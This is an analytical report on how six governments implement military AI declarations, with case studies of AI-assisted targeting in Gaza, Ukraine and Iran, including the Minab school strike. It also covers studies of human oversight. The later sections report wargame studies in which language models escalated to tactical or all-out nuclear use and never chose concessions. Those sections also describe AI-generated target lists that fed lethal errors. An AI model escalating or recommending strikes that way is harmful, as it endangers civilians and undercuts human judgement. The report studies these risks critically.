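Of six governments that have strongly supported the military AI declarations, Britain has gone furthest in turning its promises into rules for its defence ministry, but it has published very little about how those rules apply to particular weapons. France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine have published even less. All six endorsed the Political Declaration, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists them all as endorsers of the Pathways to Action. Any shortfall on these two texts would therefore be a practice gap rather than an endorsement gap.

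### The NATO principles

Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands belong to NATO, whose members adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The members agreed on six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Governability means, among other things, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles overlap heavily with the Political Declaration, so an ally that follows one already follows most of the other. Neither is legally binding, and each ally writes its own rules.

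NATO also set up a review board for data and AI, which was meant to produce a certification standard for responsible AI by the end of 2023. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive numbered JSP 936, still described the standard as under development in November 2024. NATO has been quicker to buy AI than to set this standard. In March 2025 it acquired Maven Smart System, battlefield software from the American company Palantir, about six months after setting out what it needed.

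### Britain: from a principle to a rule

The Pathways call on states to keep people accountable for decisions made with AI. Britain had adopted a similar principle four years earlier, so readers can trace the idea through the ministry's documents.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) divided responsibility for AI across the ministry, with "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Head office would set policy, and each part of the organisation would pursue the AI most relevant to it. This is sensible for a technology used in both payroll and missile defence, but it also makes it easier for a problem to arise that nobody is responsible for.

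A companion policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), set out five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under the responsibility principle, the ministry must clearly establish who is responsible for a system and how people control it throughout its life. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand.

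The ministry's example was a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to fire faster than a sailor can react. Few people would object to that, but the same reasoning could cover an officer who sends a drone to a valley with permission to attack any tank it finds. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. That rules out fewer weapons than it seems to, because Britain counts limits set in advance as human involvement.

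JSP 936 turned the principles into instructions, using "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practices. For every agreed use of a system, a project team must explain where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. If the use changes, for example from open desert to a city, the team must re-examine both, even if the software has not changed. It must also analyse how tasks are divided between people and the machine, so that there is no gap in accountability. If a system presents unacceptable risks, the ministry must halt it safely until those risks can be managed.

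These duties are much firmer than anything in the Pathways, but they have large qualifications. The directive's cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. They may tailor requirements that are impossible for a particular system if they assess and manage the extra risk.

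The specific safeguards for software that advises people are also weaker, although such software can shape a decision to kill. If a program advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of information and work out how much the program influences the decision, but neither step is compulsory.

A less obvious weakness is in the risk rating, which determines how senior the official approving a project must be. Teams rate the risk that remains if their safeguards are "in place and working as intended". For example, a program might rank targets for an officer who is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the team counts his check as a safeguard, it rates the project as though he will catch them, and the project may need less senior approval. Yet the ministry needs to find out whether a tired officer will catch mistakes. The directive singles out AI used in strikes for special attention,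 which helps, but referral to the ministry's central AI policy unit still seems to depend on the level of ethical risk.

### Who has to do what, and by when

The duties in the table come from JSP 936 and the 2022 policy. The second permanent secretary is one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

| British duty | Owner | Deadline | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a responsible AI officer | Each major defence organisation | None given | List of 17 organisations, October 2025 |
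| Report on the ethical assurance of AI | Each organisation's executive board | Every year | Summary of the first reports, October 2025 |
| Assess a project's ethical risk | Leaders of the project | At the start and after material changes | Not published |
| Approve the most serious risks | Second permanent secretary, or ministers by exception | None given | Not published |
| Review the legality of new weapons | Ministry of Defence | During development or acquisition | Process described, findings not published |
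| Review JSP 936 | Director general for delivery and strategy | At least every two years | First review due by November 2026; outcome unclear |

Annual reporting is the only duty here with an owner, a regular deadline and a published result. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from the responsible officers, who work in organisations ranging from the army and the Royal Navy to the Hydrographic Office and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Their job is to make sure that suitable procedures exist, not to test or certify systems themselves.

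The ministry called its implementation "formative" and said a shortage of qualified staff was the most significant problem across all the statements. More than half the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training. Some organisations lacked the experience to judge what suppliers were selling them.

But the summary doesn't name any weapon systems or say how many AI projects, incidents or refused approvals there were, or how many systems were withdrawn from use. Its closing paragraph refers to "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list them. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but readers can't check this from the summary.

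Outsiders also can't read the detailed method for assessing risk. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024), it has two stages. A project team first answers a short set of questions about benefits, risks and possible remedies. Projects that score medium or higher should then consult specialists, and the highest-scoring projects need more senior approval. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a set of aids developed with the ministry's research laboratory, lists the full toolkit as unavailable to the general public. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes separate guidance for suppliers that indicates how the ministry expects them to design AI and produce evidence about it.

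The ethics panel is the nearest thing to an independent check. It includes academics, an executive from the arms company BAE Systems and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. It can only advise, and it had no part in the 2022 policy on autonomous weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February. Members asked to meet more often and wanted more emphasis on ways for a person to disagree with a machine. One point raised was that AI used long before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. The ministry was being reorganised, and officials had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future.

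### A targeting web built for speed

These rules face a much harder test in the Digital Targeting Web, which the government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised by 2027. The Web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, puts the cost at £1 billion. An official quoted in *UK SDR 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025) said that the design drew on lessons from Ukraine and Gaza and that AI would manage the Web's data.

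Parliament's research office, POST, reproduces a hypothetical example from the ministry. A Royal Navy ship detects drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some, but others get through. The ship's data passes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. People are involved, as British policy requires, but it is unclear how much they can question, since the software has already combined the data and they have little time before the drones arrive.

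The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a brief for industry, asked companies to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for "machine-speed operations". It also asked for explainable software and audit trails that nobody can alter. The Pathways call for audit trails too, so this request is good evidence that the principles have reached procurement. The request for automation and speed is harder to reconcile with Britain's own warnings. Its 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges*, said that AI could compress decision times dramatically and "tax the limits of human understanding". It warned that operators might trust a program's results too much, and that a rush for advantage could lead countries to use AI in unacceptable ways.

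Britain can answer that it never claimed speed was harmful in itself. A headquarters that spots a missile launcher sooner may have more time to check what is next to it. But Project Asgard, the army's part of the web, is meant to find and strike targets faster than ever and make the army "ten times more lethal", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). An officer who saves ten minutes on finding a target could use them to check it, but the goal of greater lethality pushes him towards finding another one instead.

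RUSI, a London defence research institute much friendlier to the military, makes a similar point. Its *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) found that the human and organisational side of modern targeting had received far less attention than the technology. According to UK Defence Journal's summary, a goal such as a set number of targets in a set time can make a force more lethal but risks displacing human judgement. RUSI also found no consensus in British defence on how much the web changes, and some policymakers regard it as a continuation of the networking plans of two decades ago.

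JSP 936 assigns a risk rating to each use of AI, while RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* describes the web as a broad concept that unifies many separate capabilities. Computer Weekly named Oracle, BT and Deloitte among the suppliers with contracts under the ministry's main purchasing framework for Asgard. If one company's program labels a truck as military, another's ranks it third on a list and a third's recommends the nearest gun, each program might pass its own assessment. But if the truck turns out to be civilian, the fault may lie in how the programs worked together. The directive requires teams to consider such effects between systems, but the published rules don't name the person who must be accountable for the risk of the whole web.

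### Critics who want opposite things

Parliament has pressed the ministry both to be careful with AI and to adopt it faster. The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems wanted it to "proceed with caution", and the government replied, in Computer Weekly's account, that caution was already embedded in its approach. Thirteen months after the Lords reported, in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, the House of Commons Defence Committee was more worried that the ministry was too slow and still treated AI as a novelty. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) credits Britain with faster procurement but not with contracts or in-house expertise suited to AI. The lack of expertise may partly explain both complaints, because a ministry that can't tell whether a program works may buy it too late or trust it too much.

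JSP 936 is a better answer to the Lords than the general assurance was, because it gives specific people specific duties, but it does little to address the complaint about secrecy. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* compiled what is apparently the first public list of British military AI programmes, and reported that the ministry had refused to give details. The charity Action on Armed Violence also criticised reliance on contractors and weak safeguards in *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026). A ministry has good reason to hide what its software can recognise, but that doesn't explain why it can't publish how many systems it has assessed or how often it has refused approval.

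Overton (2026) raised a more practical objection in *Autonomous military targeting*: the ministry fails to record the civilian harm its operations cause. If this is true, it undermines the directive's demand for demonstrable reliability. Tests on a range can measure how often a program confuses a van with a launcher, but finding out how often people then act on the mistake requires records from real strikes.

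A freedom of information request showed that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI tools produce (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). JSP 936 requires labels on products made with the AI it covers, but it excludes common office tools where the risk is low, so the practice may well comply with it.

Pressure to adopt AI quickly has grown since. In June 2026 the defence secretary and senior officials wrote to all staff about adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). Drone Wars UK reported that Britain then changed prime minister once and defence secretary twice over the summer. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, found the new government even more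 ambitious for military AI than the previous one. These developments do not repeal the directive, but they will test whether officials are prepared to delay a favoured project to comply with it.

### France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea

These four governments and Britain were among the sponsors of *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the General Assembly draft that began the UN's work on military AI. Their domestic rules are harder to track than their diplomacy.

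France has the clearest doctrine of the four. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones, which may carry out some steps of an attack within limits a commander sets. In 2024 the ministry brought its AI work together under a new agency, AMIAD, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. AMIAD and the army are developing a unit of combat robots called Pendragon, and in January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral. AMIAD is clearly in charge of French military AI, but its main job is to build the technology rather than to check whether it is safe to use.

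Germany has published less policy and is spending heavily. In February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved about €540 million for loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and then dive onto a target. The suppliers are two German companies, Helsing and Stark. Helsing says that its HX-2 can find and hold a target without a continuous data link, and that a person still makes the critical decisions. Much of the public argument was about an American investor's stake in Stark. The committee had to approve the contracts, which is a real safeguard because elected members could refuse the money, but a budget vote isn't a technical review.

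The Dutch government has done more than any other to keep REAIM going. It founded the series and its expert commission, and HCSS provides the commission's secretariat, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit*. At home it has published a data science and AI strategy for 2023 to 2027, and a standing committee advises on the legality of new weapons. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a speaker from the Dutch defence ministry in A Coruña wanted rules that define responsibility across the whole chain of command and the life of a system. JSP 936 requires something close to this, but no public Dutch equivalent is known. In October 2025 the Netherlands joined the American programme for drones that fly alongside fighter jets, and that year it also agreed to pay for 600,000 drones for Ukraine. The Pathways barely address who checks how a country uses drones that another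 state has bought for its war.

South Korea, which hosted the second REAIM summit, has a strong military reason to want autonomous systems, because its population is shrinking and North Korea has a much larger army. A 2023 defence innovation plan put AI and unmanned systems at the centre of its forces. In September 2025 the defence minister announced a plan to train 500,000 "drone warriors" and buy about 11,000 training drones in 2026. The training fits the declarations' emphasis on competent users, though most of it teaches people to fly small drones rather than to judge software's recommendations. The country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used only for defence, so any binding limits on those systems have to come from the military itself.

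### Ukraine: support for the texts, and more autonomy

Ukraine endorsed both texts during its war with Russia, and it has kept adding autonomy to its weapons. In its 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, Ukraine acknowledged that it was using AI for military purposes and warned of significant risks from misuse, which it linked to Russia's invasion.

A state can support the declarations and still make its drones more autonomous. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. A common remedy for Russian jamming is software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the last few hundred metres. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this sort, and Helsing had announced an order for 6,000 HX-2 drones that February. A pilot who picks out a tank before the link fails has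 already decided to attack it, so the drone can fly more autonomously without selecting its own target. Even a drone that did select its own target could comply with the Political Declaration.

Ukraine also has good reasons to endorse the declarations. It depends on governments that support them, and it wants to distinguish its conduct from Russia's. Endorsing them restricts Ukraine little, because none forbids a weapon it needs. Its response to the binding treaty that bans anti-personnel mines suggests that it would resist one that did. In 2025 it moved to suspend its obligations under that treaty, arguing that Russia was using the mines and had never joined.

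If Ukraine's practice falls short of the declarations, it most likely does so in testing and weapons reviews. Its developers change drone software within weeks as the enemy changes its jamming, and units often try out new versions in combat. Months of trials could leave soldiers with drones that no longer work. But the declarations contain no wartime exception from testing, and a fault discovered in combat may already have killed somebody. Even if the drones perform as intended, that doesn't show that Ukraine has suitable rules for them, and it has published little about those rules.

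### The Pathways as a checklist

The table compares the six states with the Pathways' main national measures. "Not published" means no known public rule or document specific to military AI, though a ministry may have a secret one.

| State | Military AI policy | Responsible officer | Weapons reviews | Testing and training rules | Audit trails | Recent purchases and programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
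| United Kingdom | Yes, 2022 and 2024 | In 17 organisations | Yes; findings not published | Binding directive | Requested for the targeting web | Targeting web (£1 billion); £400 million for surveillance drones |
| France | Strategy, 2019; ethics opinion, 2021 | Head of AMIAD, mainly a development role | Yes; findings not published | Not published | Not published | Pendragon robots; Mistral models |
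| Germany | Army paper, 2019 | Not published | Yes; findings not published | Not published | Not published | Loitering munitions (about €540 million) |
| Netherlands | Strategy, 2023–2027 | Not published | Advisory committee; findings not published | Not published | Not published | Drones to accompany fighter jets |
| South Korea | Innovation plan, 2023 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | About 11,000 training drones |
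| Ukraine | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Millions of small drones; 33,000 guidance kits |

A state with an empty entry may still be keeping its promises. The Pathways only invite states to take these steps, and all six are parties to Additional Protocol I, so they have a legal duty to review new weapons whether or not they publish how they do it. But all six also promised, in the Political Declaration, to release appropriate information about how they carry out its measures. Secrecy is a weak excuse for publishing no rules at all. Before the British ministry released JSP 936, it replaced references to internal policies with a placeholder and left the duties in place.

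## Does human control hold in combat and in experiments?

People have usually approved the targets in the wars where armies use AI most, so human control has held in the narrow sense that most of the declarations ask for. It has been much less reliable at catching mistakes. Israeli officers reportedly spent seconds on each name in Gaza, and the Americans who approved a strike on an Iranian school in 2026 seem to have relied on records about a decade out of date. Soldiers in experiments have trusted AI advice less than critics feared, but none of them had to review thousands of targets.

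### Gaza: a list of names and a quick check

Most of what outsiders believe about Israel's targeting software comes from one investigation. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call that the army had used an AI program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. A related program, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings as targets, and did so "almost automatically" according to an earlier +972 report that The Conversation cites.

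By this account, the army gave Lavender data on known militants, and the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many of the militants' characteristics they shared. Fortune (2024) notes that the data also included some civil defence workers, so the software could have learned to treat a rescuer's habits as suspicious. People with high scores went onto a list that reportedly reached 37,000 names. An officer checked each name. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when the person came home, and the army could then bomb the house.

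Longreads (2024) reproduces one source's account of spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure the person was male. Early in the war, the army had reportedly given officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists without requiring them to look at the underlying intelligence. The sources said the army already knew that about 10% of the names were errors.

The army disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It did not deny to CNN that Lavender existed, GZERO Media reported. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, defends the Israeli position on the ground that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, though this does not show how carefully anyone checked the names first.

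The 20-second figure is also in doubt. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of a check lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", citing later reporting. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. If they are right, the most important human decision came before anyone looked at a name, when a commander chose how sure the army had to be. A lower threshold puts more people on the list, including more who don't belong there.

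It is reasonably well established that Israeli intelligence officers used AI to help find targets and that a person approved the strikes. The figures for the length of the list, the error rate and the time per check all come from unnamed officers. Fortune could not verify their accounts, and the many outlets that repeated the figures mostly relied on the same investigation.

### What 20 seconds a name would mean

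The reported figures are disputed, but if 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The 10% has to be a share of the list, because Lavender reportedly scored nearly the whole population of more than two million, and a 10% error rate across all of them would mean over 200,000 mistakes. ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official* (2024) quotes a source who put it the same way, saying that 10% of the people the army had marked for assassination were not in Hamas's military wing.

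Checking every name for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. In each shift he would approve or reject 1,440 people, including 144 listed by mistake. If he only confirmed that each person was male, he would remove the women but leave all the wrongly listed men.

| Time per name | Total hours for 37,000 names | Eight-hour shifts for one officer | Shifts for a team of 20 |
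|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 385 | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 2,313 | 116 |

A hundred analysts, spending half an hour on each name, could have checked the whole list in 23 working days. A large army could find that much staff time. If the officers' account is accurate, the checks were short because the army chose to attack quickly, not because the list was too long. The army would also have had to repeat some checks, because people move and information goes out of date.

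The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the list reportedly reached 37,000 "at one point" and the army did not attack everyone on it. The error rate also does not count relatives and neighbours, who could die in an attack on a correctly identified fighter.

### Ukraine: the last few hundred metres

Drones that guide themselves at the end of a flight keep a person involved until much closer to the target. A reconnaissance drone or another sensor first finds a target, such as a Russian armoured vehicle. Ukrainian units share such reports through systems that combine battlefield data and can recommend what to do. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva as examples. A pilot then flies an attack drone towards the vehicle and selects it on video, after which the guidance software can take over.

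The pilot can take time to select a target, within the limits set by the drone's battery and enemy action, but may have no time to reconsider afterwards. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres in about eleven seconds, and without a link the pilot can't call it off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Jamming removes the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, which the Political Declaration calls for. But a gunner can't recall a shell either, and a shell may be in the air for longer. Human control seems to hold fairly well here, because the pilot has seen the actual target moments before the drone hits it.

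Human control would hold less well if the drone searched for its own targets, but not all developers have rushed to build this, for practical reasons. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His commercial interest would more likely lead him to exaggerate what the software can do, so his low estimate is fairly credible. There are no reliable public figures on how often Ukrainian drones hit the wrong thing.

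### Iran: from a yellow box to a strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that NATO also bought, more heavily than in any earlier campaign. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and an analyst confirms or corrects each label. Another program ranks the aircraft and missiles that could reach the target by time, distance and fuel. A user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

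This software is used within an older process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes six steps, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff compile thousands of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike. Planners turn the results into a war plan, and an operations staff issues orders to the units. People are involved at every step, and Maven mostly shortens the time between steps.

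Accounts of what the language model did are harder to reconcile. The model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which the US government had just banned after a contract dispute. The Decoder relays a *Washington Post* report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Joshi says Claude didn't recommend targets directly but helped coordinate the other parts of Maven. Both can be true if "the system" means Maven as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by category, such as radar stations or senior officers, and to produce new lists within minutes of seeing damage reports. American planners also reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, but the reports don't describe what it did.

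No official has said how long a person looked at each target in Iran. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or one about every four minutes. These averages don't measure review time, because many teams worked in parallel and staff can prepare a list of fixed targets long before a war, but they indicate how much checking the system had to support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI could turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds.

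CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its better evidence is a remark by Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, which is less than two minutes of analysis per hour. If software such as Maven does all the collecting, an analyst can spend the full hour on one target or give 33 targets the same brief analysis as before. The figures from Iran suggest that commanders used much of the time saved to strike more targets.

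In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. With the smaller cell, far fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake. CSIS had access to unpublished Palantir documents and demonstrations, which are good evidence of how Maven works but weaker evidence of how tired officers use it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that Maven's exact role in the campaign is unclear.

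### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible, but as of September the military had not formally acknowledged this.

The building had been part of a neighbouring Iranian naval base until a fence separated the two some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The school then went onto a target list, which Klare describes as AI-generated, without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Decoder adds that the military missed a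 note identifying the building as a school.

Officials have given different explanations. In March, some told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review were blaming old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). These accounts are partly compatible, since people failed to update a record, software may have turned that record into a recommendation, and other people approved it. In late October, the inquiry was still unpublished and the role of AI was unresolved.

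Defense One blames the failure on planners acquiring targets faster than they could verify them. But speed can't explain the whole failure, because the wrong record had been in the database for years and a slower staff might have trusted it too. An officer who spent an hour on the target using the same database would have had little reason to object without other information. Semafor notes that public sources showed a school and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But someone had to ask for a comparison of old and new images, and nobody outside the inquiry knows whether anyone did.

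The Pentagon also had fewer people responsible for preventing accidental attacks on civilians. Congress had created an office for that purpose, but Hegseth cut it back sharply soon after he took office, according to Michigan Public (2026). A UN mission, which counted 157 deaths, found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The strike's legality under humanitarian law depends largely on whether the planners took feasible steps to verify the target, and the best evidence on that question is the unpublished review.

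### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

Two recent studies tested military personnel for automation bias, which leads people to defer to software, and for its reverse, algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Neither study found the deference that lawyers and ethicists often expect from officers.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a test that 702 members of the public, of similar age and education, had taken in 2022. Each participant saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly. In most rounds a human analyst or an AI system then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

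Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the relevant trials. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely to do so. The cadets also took into account how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine hardly mattered. Kahn and colleagues think military education, including training with AI, is a plausible reason, but they don't claim to have proved it.

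I would be careful about that explanation for another reason.

The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the public, and guessing would give about 50%. People who can work out the answer themselves have less reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. More accurate software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

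The other study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is closer to real targeting because it used a replica of a decision support system that an army had used to select targets. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the software gave more detailed information.

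Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Being reluctant to approve strikes is also different from spotting the wrong ones, since an officer who distrusts every recommendation equally will reject good targets along with bad. More importantly, the experiments tested individuals who were asked for their judgement, whereas the officers in Abraham's account said the army had already approved the lists and did not require them to look further. An officer with no automation bias could still approve a name in 20 seconds under those orders.

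Aversion to automated systems can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

No government says it will let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control. A model could still write the assessment or the list of options that a leader reads. Researchers have therefore put models in simulated crises to see what they choose.

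In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, occasionally to nuclear use. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Escalation remains a concern with newer models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents and misunderstandings, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

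| Model | Games with nuclear signalling | With tactical nuclear use | With threats of strategic nuclear strikes | With all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because the accident rule escalated a lower, though already extreme, choice. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing badly.

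Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause. The exact percentages also mean little with only 21 games.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and eight models from American and Chinese developers answered multiple-choice questions about them. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The share of answers that threatened nuclear force ranged from 8% to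 22% across the models.

This result differs from Payne's partly because his games lasted almost 16 turns on average. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each of 16 independent turns would lead to nuclear use in a little over a quarter of games, which is still far below his 64% to 86%. The set-up probably explains the rest of the difference. His models had an opponent to beat, a memory of earlier betrayals and a contest that somebody had to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time.

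The more useful finding for a headquarters is that the same model often answered the same question differently. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees a single confident answer and can't tell that another run might have produced a different one. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

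Neither experiment shows what happens when a person is in charge. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their fixed menu left out options a real adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information. When they allowed "None of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. The results also don't measure Maven, where the model helps find and sort targets in a war that people have already started.

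### The risks Bletchley named

The governments at Bletchley worried about misuse, loss of control and unpredictable advances. The combat evidence fits these categories badly, since the users in Gaza and Iran were authorised and the software did not escape its operators' control. People kept the formal power to say no but, if the reports are right, lacked the time, information or encouragement to use it. The military declarations address this problem better because they call for training against automation bias, though such training would not have corrected the error in the map of Minab.

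Unpredictability fits the experiments better. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. The Political Declaration's advice to test a system within its defined uses is therefore sound, and a crisis with a deadline is a different use from a planning exercise without one. The accidents in Payne's games are also relevant to loss of control because they show how one unintended action can decide the outcome of a crisis that a model's own choices have already made dangerous.

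### Could AI make war less deadly for civilians?

The armed forces that use these systems make a serious argument that people also commit terrible mistakes without AI. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare a target with more records than an analyst could open. Minab is evidence both for this argument and against it. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think an automatic check against a public service such as Google Maps could have flagged the site for human review. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

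Using AI to raise objections seems much safer than using it to propose targets, because a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, while a false target may kill a family. Objections from AI also give the reviewer a source other than the one that produced the recommendation, which was missing in Minab.

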